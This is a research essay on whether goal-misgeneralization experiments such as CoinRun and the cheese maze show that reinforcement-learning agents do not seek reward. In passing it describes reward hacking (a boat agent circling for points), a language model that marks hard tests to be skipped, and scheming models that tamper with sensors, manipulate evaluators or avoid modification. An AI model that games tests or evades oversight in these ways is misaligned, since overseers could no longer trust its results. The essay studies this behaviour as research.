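# Whether goal-misgeneralization tests show that reinforcement learning agents do not seek reward

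## What reward does in training, and what it would mean to seek it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, a rule from its designers gives the outcome a score, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring behavior more likely. When conditions change after training, some of these programs still act competently but pursue something other than what the designers rewarded, a failure that researchers call goal misgeneralization. In the best-known case, a video-game character learned to reach a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When experimenters moved the coin, the character generally ignored it and ran to the end. Some readers take such results as evidence that these programs never sought reward. Others reply that nothing in the test showed the character where the reward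 now was, so even a program that sought reward could not have found it. Judging between these views requires knowing what reward does during training and what it would mean for a program to seek it.

### The coin game

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games for testing how well learning programs cope with unfamiliar levels. In one of them, CoinRun, the character starts at the far left and has to get past saws, pacing enemies and chasms to reach a coin. Software generates a different layout for each level, so memorizing a sequence of button presses does not work. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program on a version in which the coin is always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Touching the coin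 gives a reward of 10 and ends the level, and nothing else gives any reward.

The agent is the program that plays the game. At each step in CoinRun, it receives an observation, a 64-by-64-pixel color image, and responds with one of 15 actions, each a combination of buttons. The policy is the network that takes in the image and outputs a probability for each action. The software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. An episode is one attempt at a level. The reward function is the designers' rule, which gives 10 for the coin and 0 otherwise, and the reward signal is the number it produces at a given step.

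Training tries to raise the return, a sum of the rewards still to come in which later ones count for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

$r_t$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that Langosco and colleagues set to 0.999. At that setting, a coin 100 steps away is worth about 9.05 and a coin 500 steps away about 6.06, so a quick route to the coin scores higher than a slow one even though the reward for the coin is the same.

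### How the reward changes the policy

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced the training algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. In PPO, the current policy plays for a fixed number of steps (256 in the coin experiment) while the software records every image, action and reward. The algorithm then uses the recording to change the network's parameters, and play resumes with the updated network. The coin agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels.

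To adjust anything, the algorithm needs to know whether each action turned out better or worse than expected. In PPO the expectation comes from a critic. The policy, in this setting also called the actor, chooses the actions; the critic is another part of the network, which forecasts the discounted reward still to come from a given image. If $V(s)$ is the forecast for image $s$, the basic comparison is

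$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Suppose the character stands beside the coin and the critic's forecast is 9. A jump that touches the coin brings 10 and ends the episode, which leaves nothing further to forecast, so $\delta = 10 - 9 = +1$. A jump into a chasm brings 0 and also ends the episode, so $\delta = -9$. Farther back in the level every reward is 0 and the comparison rests on the critic alone: a move that takes the forecast from 7 to 7.5 has a $\delta$ of about +0.49. PPO adds up the $\delta$s from an action onward, with declining weights, to get an estimate of how much better the action was than expected. This estimate is the advantage, $\hat{A}_t$. In the simplest version of the method the parameters $\theta$ then move in the direction

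$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat{A}_t\,\nabla_\theta \ln p_t(\theta),$$

where $N$ is the number of recorded steps and $p_t(\theta)$ is the probability that the policy gives to its recorded action at step $t$ on seeing image $s_t$. Actions with a positive advantage become more probable and actions with a negative one less so. PPO adds a brake. At the setting that Langosco and colleagues used, an update has nothing more to gain once it has made a good action 20 percent more probable than before, or a bad one 20 percent less. A separate term trains the critic by penalizing the squared gap between its forecasts and targets that the algorithm computes from the recorded rewards.

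### Where the number goes

In the formula for the policy's update, the reward appears only inside $\hat{A}_t$. The policy takes an image as input and does not receive the reward. The game passes the reward to the training algorithm, which later uses it to change the policy's parameters. Langosco and colleagues trained with reward normalization, which rescales rewards before the update, so the algorithm does not use the game's raw reward of 10.

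The software also keeps the observation and the reward separate. Gymnasium's *Env* documents a widely used interface between environments and learning programs, in which each step returns the two as separate items. The sample code in OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), which plays CoinRun with random button presses, stores the image and the reward in different variables and never reads the reward. A human player gets information the network lacks, because the interactive mode described in *Procedurally Generated Game-Like RL Environments*, the software package's page, shows the score at the side of the screen. Designers can add information to the agent's image. An earlier release of CoinRun drew the character's velocity on it, and the package still has an option to do this in some games, but it lists no such option for reward.

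The coin agent also could not have detected a reward by looking back at what it had just seen. Its network has no memory and sees one frame at a time, so it cannot compare the current frame with the previous one. And because touching the coin ends the episode, no frame in training showed the level after a reward.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, describes reward in the usual way. Its diagram has an arrow labeled "reward" running from the environment into the agent, and it says that the agent "always learns to maximize its reward." This is consistent with the mechanics described above because Sutton and Barto use "agent" for the learner and the decision maker together, so their agent includes the training algorithm, which receives the reward. Experimenters later place only the policy in a changed level.

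*Models Don't "Get Reward"* argues that training is less like giving a dog a biscuit when it sits than like breeding from the dogs that sat. The comparison is correct that the model never receives the reward, but PPO adjusts one network in small steps rather than selecting among many. A network can still learn to predict reward without receiving it as an input, so it does not follow, as the essay concludes, that a learned goal will obviously not be "get more reward". The critic learns to forecast reward from pixels, and in the coin agent it shares an image-processing network with the actor. Whether the policy uses any such forecast can't be determined from the architecture alone.

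Once training stops, the parameters stay fixed. The game can still compute a reward at every step, and researchers need it to see that the agent's score has dropped. But the reward no longer produces advantage estimates or updates, and the policy picks its actions without using the critic. The coin agent therefore can't distinguish a test level with a reward of 10 from one with no reward if the pixels match. It has no test-time feedback, meaning information during the test about whether reward has arrived. This is true of the common setup but not of all reinforcement learning, since a designer can include past rewards in the policy's input or keep the updates running during the test.

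### Three things an agent might pursue

During training, the coin, the right-hand end of the level and the reward are all in the same place, so an agent that reliably gets there might be pursuing any of them. Touching the coin is the intended goal, and the reward function rewards it. The right-hand end is a correlate, a feature that went with reward in training but can be separated from it. Pursuing reward itself could mean two things. An agent might pursue whatever the reward process rewards, in which case it would go to the coin as long as that was rewarded, and to a gem if the designers switched the reward to gems. Or it might pursue the delivered number, in which case it would also be satisfied with a software fault that issued a 10 for nothing, or with a chance to write the 10 into memory itself.

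| What the agent pursues | Training levels | Coin moves, rule unchanged | Agent learns that a gem now pays instead | Coin still pays, but the agent can write the number itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coin | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| The right-hand end | Goes to the end, where the coin is | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Goes to the end |
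| Whatever the reward process pays for | Goes to the coin | Depends on where it expects payment | Goes to the gem | Goes to the coin |
| The delivered number | Goes to the coin | Depends on where it expects payment | Goes to the gem | Writes the number |

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023), a study of whether AI systems might fake good behavior during training, divides reward more finely still. It describes models that intrinsically value doing well in the current episode, as measured by some part of the reward process. Depending on the part, such a model might tamper with sensor readings, manipulate the people or models that do the evaluating, or alter figures in a database. A model that wanted to maximize its reward over all time would fall outside this category, because it would care about reward beyond the episode. Most of these distinctions have no practical effect for a game agent with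 15 possible actions, since none of those actions can directly alter the register that stores the reward, but they begin to matter for systems that can read and edit files.

### Two definitions of reward-seeking

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues against expecting trained agents to care mainly about reward. The essay defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that obtains a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over doing the task without reward. In Turner's example, a reward optimizer would take the reward that normally comes with eating pizza and skip the pizza. Because the definition depends only on the agent's choices, the agent need not represent reward or search for it. A later note limits the essay to methods of PPO's general type.

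The second definition comes from work on language models, which developers also train by reinforcement learning; *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, starts from PPO, including its critic. In this work, a grader, meaning whatever scores the model's output, plays the role of the reward function. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) say a model seeks reward to the extent that it has some internal picture of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what that grader will reward. They measure this by changing those beliefs and observing how much the model's behavior changes. Their "grader" includes evaluators and deployment monitors as well as the training process. They treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given kind of task, so a model may seek reward when it writes code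 but not in ordinary chat. Their definition covers models that want the grader's approval for its own sake and models that want it only as a means, for instance to avoid modification.

The two definitions often agree, but they classify some agents differently. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, an agent learned to circle forever, crashing into targets for points, and never finished the race. This looks like getting reward without doing the task, which fits Turner's description at least within that game. Højmark and colleagues exclude this agent by name because nothing suggests that it represented a grader or held beliefs about one. A language model can also cheat without reasoning about what earns reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, mentions a model that, out of a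 narrow learned habit, marks difficult software tests to be skipped.

The definitions also disagree in the opposite case, which is the one that bears on the coin game. Here an agent acts on its expectations about reward, but those expectations are wrong, so it goes where it expects reward and gets none. By Turner's definition it looks like a failure, since it obtains little reward. By the 2026 definition it can be a thorough reward-seeker, because a change in its expectations would send it somewhere else. The second definition is more useful for interpreting a test in which the reward has moved, because it separates what an agent seeks from what it knows. It is also harder to apply to a small game-playing network, which may have nothing that counts as a belief about a grader. Højmark and colleagues concede that the boundary is not sharp. In a looser version that applies to both kinds of system,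 a reward-seeker acts on what it expects the reward process to reward, and would abandon the task or any correlate if it expected the reward elsewhere, whereas a correlate-follower pursues its correlate whatever it expects about reward.

The coin test does not directly apply either definition. The moved coin is still both the task and the source of reward, so the agent never faces Turner's choice between the two. The experimenters moved the coin but did not change or measure any expectations the agent might have had about reward. They observed the agent run past the coin, which was worth 10 points, and the remaining question is what that behavior shows about the agent's aim.

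## The coin, cheese and key experiments

Langosco and colleagues ran the coin test and three others on the same plan. They trained an agent in levels where the reward coincided with some other feature, then put it in altered levels where the two were separated and recorded where it went. All the agents lacked memory and learned from pixels by PPO. Except where the experimenters deliberately mixed altered levels into training, each agent first saw those levels in the test and did no further learning there. The results held when the team repeated the training from different random starting points.

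### The coin

In the test levels, Langosco and colleagues put the coin at a random spot that the character could reach. The agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the hazards on the way. The researchers counted capability failures, in which the character dies or gets stuck, on levels like those in training. On the test levels, they counted goal misgeneralization failures, in which the character reaches the end without getting the coin.

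A character that runs through a whole level will often touch the coin by accident, so the number of missed coins is hard to interpret on its own. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often a policy would miss the coin if it could not see it. Their agent missed the coin less often than that, even when every training level had the coin at the end. The coin may therefore have influenced this agent's behavior, but much too little to make the agent reliably go for it.

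Two later teams repeated the experiment and found less evidence that the agent was drawn to the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) used a different training algorithm and a network with memory, so their result does not depend on the original network's lack of memory. They averaged results from ten training runs, testing each trained agent on 1,000 episodes. The agents earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or invisible, which suggests that they picked up coins only when the coins happened to be in their path.

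Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in *CoinRun* at the original scale and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13 percent of them. Their baseline, a script that chooses at random among moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right, got the coin in 55.50 percent. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the trained agent's lead of 3.63 percentage points could come simply from its skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

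They also looked at what the agent did after it had passed a coin. In one level, it reached the end wall and kept jumping against it indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it. An agent that the team had retrained to seek the coin turned back in the same situation and took it, so turning back was possible. The percentages from different teams are not directly comparable. Armstrong and colleagues note that their score differs a good deal from the original, and that one of the original experimenters confirmed using a different baseline.

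When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels, the agent missed far fewer coins in the test, and more randomization helped further. A reader called adamShimi, commenting on an early write-up of the experiments, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), estimated that the 2 percent change reduced the misses about threefold. adamShimi also noticed that capability failures became more common as randomization increased, and wondered whether the agent had learned that running right was not enough but was not yet competent at anything else.

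Shah and colleagues varied where the coin could stand instead of how often it moved. They trained one agent with coins spread evenly over three positions, 80, 90 and 100 percent of the way along the level. In the test, this agent went for coins anywhere in the level, including parts where it had never seen one. The network and the algorithm could evidently produce a coin-seeking agent, but in the original training levels it had never mattered whether the agent went for the coin or for the end.

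### The cheese

In the next experiment, the agent is a mouse that starts at the bottom left of a maze and earns reward by reaching a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. In the test, the cheese could be anywhere, but the mouse ignored it and went to the upper right corner.

Langosco and colleagues then trained further agents with the cheese at a random position inside a square region at the upper right, and increased the side of that region from 1 to 16. At size 1 the cheese is always in the corner, but at larger sizes a mouse that always heads for the exact corner will often miss it even in training. The agents did better on fully random mazes as the region grew, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, which the experimenters found somewhat surprising.

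In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied these same networks more closely. They concentrated on the size-5 agent, which was trained with the cheese always in the top-right five-by-five block of squares, and tested it in mazes with the cheese outside that block. They kept only mazes with a fork, a square where the route to the cheese and the route to the corner separate, since in other mazes the mouse need not choose. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of the remaining 5,239 runs. The agents from sizes 1 and 2 did not pursue cheese outside the corner block at all. The common description of the maze agent as ignoring cheese is therefore true for the smallest training regions but not for size 5.

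The size-5 mouse's behavior at a fork was partly predictable. Mini and colleagues fitted a statistical model with three inputs: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The model predicted with 82.4 percent accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that it would. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was near the fork or the corner. Distance from the corner mattered most, and accuracy fell to 75.9 percent without it.

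The straight-line distance between the fork and the cheese also seemed to matter, even after accounting for the number of steps. This would be odd if the mouse were collecting discounted reward efficiently, because the discount depends only on the number of steps. Mini and colleagues are less confident about the effect of straight-line distance than about the effect of steps, but they conclude that the network has several goals and that the layout of the maze influences which one it pursues. In some mazes the mouse went to neither the cheese nor the corner, so even these two goals do not explain all of its behavior.

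The network encodes the cheese's position. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128 about halfway through the network, whose activity follows where the cheese is. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers laid over the maze. They replaced the activity in those 11 channels with activity recorded in a different maze. This changed the most likely move at the fork in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11 percent when it was in the same place. They also raised a single number in one channel, out of 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network, and the mouse often went to the corresponding place in the maze. A failure to detect the cheese is therefore not enough to explain why this mouse sometimes passes it up.

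### Yellow gem or red line

The coin and cheese experiments test whether an agent pursues an object or a location. Langosco and colleagues designed a second maze experiment in which location could not guide the agent, because objects were placed at random in both training and testing. In training, the agent got the reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line. In the test, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent could go to the object with its old target's color or the one with its shape.

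The agent went to the yellow gem rather than the red line 89 percent of the time (n = 102), not counting runs in which it had to pass through the line to reach the gem. It also occasionally got stuck in a corner. In an earlier version by jbkjr and Langosco, the agent was trained to reach a yellow gem and then tested with a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star, so it again followed color over shape.

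Neither test object is a yellow line, which is what the agent was rewarded for collecting in training, so whether the result counts as an error depends on what the designers wanted. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to collect lines. The experiment is better evidence about how an agent extends a learned target to new objects than about whether it will pass up something it had learned to collect.

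Color does not always win. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents on targets that combined one of four shapes with one of three colors. They then gave each agent mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, using 276 different pairs and 100 episodes per pair. Some of the objects had shapes or a color that no agent had seen in training. The choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modeled the probability of choosing object $A$ over object $B$ as

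$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B))}}.$$

With scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs, this formula correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs. But shape generally influenced these agents' choices more than color did. Brown and Young attribute this to the agents' convolutional image-processing networks, though the agents in the yellow-gem experiment had convolutional networks too. The two studies used different shapes, colors, image sizes and lengths of training, and any of these could explain the different results. The formula's accuracy is not enough to conclude that such agents learn colors in general.

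### Keys and chests

In the last experiment, the maze contains keys and chests. A key goes into the agent's inventory when the agent reaches it, and opening a chest uses up one key. The agent earns reward for each chest it opens and nothing for picking up keys. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys had no use.

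The agent took a detour to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. This gained nothing and reduced the discounted return by delaying the reward. The screen shows the collected keys in its top right corner, and occasionally the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach those pictures while a chest stayed shut. Langosco and colleagues report that the return was much lower on the test levels than in training, but they give no count of how often each behavior occurred.

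Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that the agent may have learned to value keys because it picks up keys more often than it opens chests. In the comments on the 2021 write-up, adamShimi suggested instead that the agent had learned to collect all the keys and then open all the chests. This is reasonable, because the agent did keep opening chests. It usually earned its reward late, whereas the coin agent could finish a level without the coin. Collecting keys was also less closely tied to reward than reaching the end of a level was. In the coin agent's training, the coin was always at the end, so reaching the end meant reaching the coin, while collecting keys only made it possible to open chests.

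### A definition in terms of behavior

A broken agent and an agent with the wrong goal can both score badly. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues borrowed a framework that compares two explanations of a run. One explanation is that an "agent" produced it, meaning something that acts to achieve a goal. The other is that a "device" did, meaning a fixed rule from inputs to actions with no goal behind it. If $\tau$ is the trajectory, the full record of what happened in a run, the probabilities under the two explanations are

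$$P_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} w(R)\,P(\tau \mid R), \qquad P_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} w(d)\,P(\tau \mid d).$$

The left side is the agent mixture. It sums over a list of candidate goals, each written as a reward function $R$, and $w(R)$ is the weight each candidate gets before anyone looks at the run. $P(\tau \mid R)$ is the probability that something pursuing $R$ would produce this run. It is often set proportional to $e^{R(\tau)}$, so that runs scoring higher on $R$ are more probable. The right side is the device mixture, which is the same kind of weighted sum over a list of fixed rules, each written as $d$.

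By their definition, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the test is low and, on average over its test runs, $P_{\text{agent}}(\tau)$ is larger than $P_{\text{device}}(\tau)$. This means the policy scores badly but acts more like something with a goal than something without one. The same quantities indicate which goal fits, because the weight on each candidate goal after the run is proportional to $w(R)\,P(\tau \mid R)$.

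To check the definition, Langosco and colleagues computed both mixtures in a 20-by-20 grid, where an agent moves up, down, left or right toward a goal square. They scripted four types of run. The table gives the results as negative logarithms, so a smaller number means a more probable run.

| Scripted run | Agent mixture, $-\log P_{\text{agent}}$ | Device mixture, $-\log P_{\text{device}}$ | Probability that an agent produced it |
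|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place; takes the shortest path there | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved; takes the shortest path to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| New starting square; moves at random unless it meets a memorized path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved; takes the shortest path to the new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Under the definition, the run to the old goal square counted as the work of an agent and the random wandering as the work of a device, as intended. But the experimenters had constructed these clear cases without using a trained network. The calculations become intractable for anything as large as CoinRun, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful list of candidate goals is hard to write down. In the four game experiments, they instead proposed a goal that seemed to fit the behavior.

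Shah and colleagues also require that the model be capable of achieving the intended goal in the test setting. They count a model as capable of a task if it could be tuned to do the task well with little training compared with learning from scratch. This excludes an agent that misses the coin because it cannot reach it. They also state that a model can meet their definition without any internal representation of a goal or any desire to pursue it. The term can therefore apply to a wide range of systems, and their examples include language models and an agent that follows a misleading partner. But calling a behavior goal misgeneralization establishes very little about what happens inside the network.

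### Training remedies

In a later study, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) found that a few counterexamples are not always enough, despite the 2 percent result in CoinRun. They call a level "distinguishing" if the agent can lose reward by pursuing the correlate there, as in a maze with the cheese away from the usual corner.

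Their first theorem shows that levels of this kind can be too rare to rule out a policy that pursues the correlate. The reward is scaled so that the return in any level lies between 0 and 1, and a share $\alpha$ of the training levels is distinguishing. A policy that pursues the correlate perfectly loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. Real training only gets within some $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average return. If $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, training might end with the correlate-following policy. This could happen, for instance, if 1 percent of the levels are distinguishing and training gets within 0.02 of the best average. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. Which policy training finds depends on what the network and the algorithm learn most readily.

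Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a different training objective, based on regret. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ is the gap between the best return that any policy could get there and the return that this policy gets:

$$G(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta).$$

Minimax regret training looks for the policy with the smallest regret on levels chosen by an adversary to maximize that regret. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary will keep choosing mazes with the cheese far from the corner. According to the second theorem, a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum loses at most $\varepsilon$ on any mix of levels from the specified range, however rare those levels would have been in ordinary training.

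The experiments used three small grid worlds, with simplified maps instead of pixel images. In one, cheese usually lay in a corner. In another, it usually lay on a dish. The third had 3 keys and 10 chests in the usual levels, and the numbers were reversed in the distinguishing ones. Under ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mix, agents in the corner and key worlds misgeneralized until about 10 percent of training levels were distinguishing. In the dish world, 1 percent was enough to prevent misgeneralization. The 2 percent figure is therefore specific to CoinRun, where Langosco and colleagues had not tried smaller nonzero shares.

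The regret-based methods did better in most cases. They approximate the adversary by storing the levels in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return and training on them more often. In the corner world, all of them generalized correctly with 1 percent distinguishing levels. The strongest version, which also edits stored levels and calculates the best possible return exactly, generalized correctly in all three worlds at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. But the best possible return cannot normally be calculated exactly. When the same method estimated it from the agent's past play, it did worse than ordinary training in the key world, where an agent seldom gets a high return in the distinguishing levels by luck. The approach also assumes that designers can generate levels that separate the goal from its correlates, and that the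 reward function is correct in those levels.

Armstrong and colleagues tried a remedy that needs no reward information from the test levels, where the coin is moved. Their agent first explored 50 such levels and recorded the images from the first 50 steps of each. A proprietary algorithm called ACE compared those images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions. One matched reaching the right-hand end and the other matched getting the coin. A person could then choose between them by looking at one picture for each. After 100,000 more steps of training on the chosen candidate, the agent got the coin in 71.70 percent of test levels, compared with 59.13 percent for the standard agent. A version that skipped the human choice and tried to satisfy both candidates at once got it in 65.42 percent. The result indicates that the training data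 contained enough information to propose "get the coin" as a possible goal, and that a single choice between two candidates was enough to select it.

Later training on the correct goal may not erase what an agent learned earlier. Brown and Young trained copies of their 12 single-target agents on a second target, which gave 96 more agents. After the second stage, the agents were still drawn to features of the first target, even when those features were irrelevant to the new task. When the two targets shared a feature, the agents' preference for it grew stronger, and they learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained first on red crosses and then on black crosses would tend to put more weight on the cross shape and less on black than an agent trained only on black crosses. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, with one algorithm and one type of network, so the sizes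 of these effects are less certain than the general pattern.

### What the experimenters concluded

Langosco and colleagues concluded that rewarding an agent correctly does not guarantee that it will pursue what the reward function rewards. They say goal misgeneralization can occur only if the training levels are varied enough to teach skills that carry over to new levels, and if something correlates with the intended goal in training but not later. They consider both conditions common in practice. Whether an agent then learns the intended goal or the correlate depends, they think, on which is easier to learn, and the correlate may be easier because it involves simpler features or comes up more often. They compare this with evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced humans who care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have.

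"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" attributes particular goals cautiously. "Move right" fits the coin agent's behavior, but "go to a tall wall that faces left" might fit too. The paper reports further tests to decide between the two, on the critic and with an end wall the character could pass through. It says that for its main purpose, it is enough that some plausible correlate explains the behavior. It does not investigate whether the networks search internally for ways to achieve a goal.

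"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" compares the intended goal only with a correlate: the coin with the right-hand end, the cheese with the corner, the line with the gem, and the chests with the keys. The other three experiments therefore share the limits of the coin test. They neither offered reward apart from the object that normally brought it nor changed what the agent could expect to be rewarded for. The gridworld check had the same restriction, since its candidate goals were all squares on the grid. The paper describes an agent that pursues "a goal other than the training reward", which can sound like a finding that the agent does not want reward. In the paper's formal definition, however, the reward $R$ is a function of states and actions, so pursuing $R$ in CoinRun means going for the coin. The paper gives strong evidence that the agent does not do this. Other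 writers have drawn the further inference that the agent never aimed at reward.

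## The argument that these agents never aimed at reward

A character that runs past a coin worth 10 points appears to have no interest in points. Written out in full, the inference from the coin test to that conclusion has five steps:

1. The agent is competent in the test levels. It gets past the hazards and reaches the end.
2. The reward has moved, because the coin has moved.
3. The agent does not follow the reward. It runs past the coin.
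4. A competent agent that aimed at reward would have followed it.
5. Therefore the agent did not aim at reward.

The conclusion follows if the first four steps are true. The experimenters observed the first three, but step 4 is disputed. None of the experiments included an agent known to aim at reward, so there is no record of what such an agent does when the coin moves. Step 4 also assumes that the agent could tell where the reward had gone, which critics of the argument deny.

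Even the first three steps do not fit all the experiments. They fit the coin agent, which is the best case for the argument, and the mouse whose cheese was always in the corner during training. The mouse from the size-5 region usually did reach the cheese at a fork, so step 3 is mostly false for it. In the maze with the yellow gem and the red line, neither object had brought any reward in training, so it is unclear where the reward moved. In the last experiment, the reward stayed in the chests and the agent usually collected it late.

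### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The tests could support a weak conclusion or a strong one. The weak conclusion is that training an agent on a reward function does not guarantee that the agent will maximize it. The strong conclusion is that the agent had no aim concerning reward at all.

The weak conclusion does not need step 4. One exception is enough to refute a guarantee, and a competent agent that leaves 10 points uncollected is an exception, regardless of why it does so. Langosco and colleagues draw this conclusion, and later experiments by other teams make it hard to doubt.

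Langosco and colleagues compare the coin agent's training to a known problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program tries to infer a reward function from observed behavior. If the behavior is optimal under two different reward functions, observing more of it in the same situations cannot show which one is right. The coin agent's training levels likewise rewarded coin-seeking and running to the end equally. Anyone studying the trained agent faces the same problem, because several different aims can produce the same run to the right.

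The strong conclusion, that these agents never aimed at reward, implies that they pursued only something that correlated with it. This is a claim about what an agent would do if it had different expectations about reward, which the experimenters never varied. The conclusion also rules out a partial interest in reward. Showing that reward was not an agent's main goal would not be enough, because Mini and colleagues' study of the size-5 mouse suggests that even a small network can have several goals at once.

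Neither Langosco and colleagues nor Turner concludes that these agents never aimed at reward. Turner comes closer in *Reward is not the optimization target*, which predicts that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to "intrinsically and primarily value their reward signal." But "primarily" leaves room for a weaker interest in reward, which Turner expects generally intelligent agents to have. The essay also does not cite the coin tests. A reader can reach the stronger conclusion by combining the test results with Turner's thesis.

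### What the critic expected

The best evidence for the strong conclusion comes from the critic, the part of the network that forecasts reward. Langosco and colleagues averaged the critic's forecasts over images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin (n = 950). The forecast was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but the coin made no statistically significant difference at any stage. The team also measured how strongly the forecast responded to small changes in each pixel, and found that it responded at least as strongly to changes in the end wall as to changes in the coin.

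The critic had therefore learned to expect reward at the wall. This alone gives little support to the strong conclusion, because an agent steering by the critic's forecast would also have run past the coin. To test whether the actor followed the forecast, the experimenters let the character walk through the end wall. In a typical run, the forecast peaked at about step 35, when the character was just left of the wall. An actor that followed the forecast should have stopped there, or come back after passing through. The actor kept moving right and went through the wall every time the character reached it (n = 114).

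The formula for $\delta$ shows how poor this move was by the critic's standard. Suppose the forecast drops from 9 to 7 as the character passes through the wall. No reward arrives, so

$$\delta = 0 + 0.999 \times 7 - 9 \approx -2.$$

PPO would have tended to make a move with this result less likely during training, but the agent was not updated during the test, and the actor repeated the move in every run. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor had learned to move right while the critic had learned to value the wall. They add that this kind of mismatch could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic's predictions were correct.

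The actor therefore does not pursue even the network's own forecast of reward. This counts against the most obvious way for such a network to seek reward, which would be to choose moves that raise the critic's forecast, but it does not rule out other ways. As jbkjr and Langosco note, the actor does not use the critic's forecast to choose its actions, so the forecast need not match any expectation the actor has. The end wall was also solid in training, so neither the actor nor the critic had learned anything about the space beyond it. Anyone who holds that this agent sought reward would have to suppose that the actor has a second forecast of its own, and the experiments give no sign of one.

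### Cautions about looking inside the network

An earlier analysis of the critic is less reliable. jbkjr and Langosco used tools that other researchers had built to study a CoinRun agent. One of these, attribution, estimates how much each part of the image raises or lowers the critic's forecast. The coin seemed to raise the forecast in ordinary levels, but generally not in levels where it had been moved. They also looked for features, which are patterns of network activity that respond to particular things on the screen. In ordinary levels one feature seemed to detect coins, but in the altered levels several features responded to coins mixed with buzzsaws or colored ground.

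jbkjr and Langosco call the feature results somewhat inconclusive. They also tracked the critic's forecast through one complete run and thought it plausible, though not certain, that the forecast reacted to the coin. It reacted far more strongly as the character approached the right-hand wall.

Jacob Hilton, a co-author of the Procgen paper, agreed in a comment on jbkjr and Langosco's write-up that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level. But Hilton raised four cautions about the attribution analysis:

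- The network had learned on the original version of CoinRun, while the altered levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks some gray squares at the top left of the screen. The test images were therefore less familiar to the network than the team may have realized.
- The team used the altered levels both to choose which features to examine and to compute the attribution. A coin feature could still have influenced the forecast there, but too weakly to make the selection.
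- If the coin did lose influence, there are two possible reasons. The early layers may have responded less to it, or the later layers may have given that response less weight. Hilton thought it was probably a mixture of both.
- The pictures that illustrate a feature come from its most extreme examples. Coins can appear in most of these pictures even if the feature gives them little weight.

Hilton's cautions weaken any claim that the critic could not detect the coin. They apply less to the 950-image comparison, which used the critic's forecasts directly and did not depend on a choice of features. They do not affect the permeable-wall result, which requires only that the critic's forecast drops beyond the wall.

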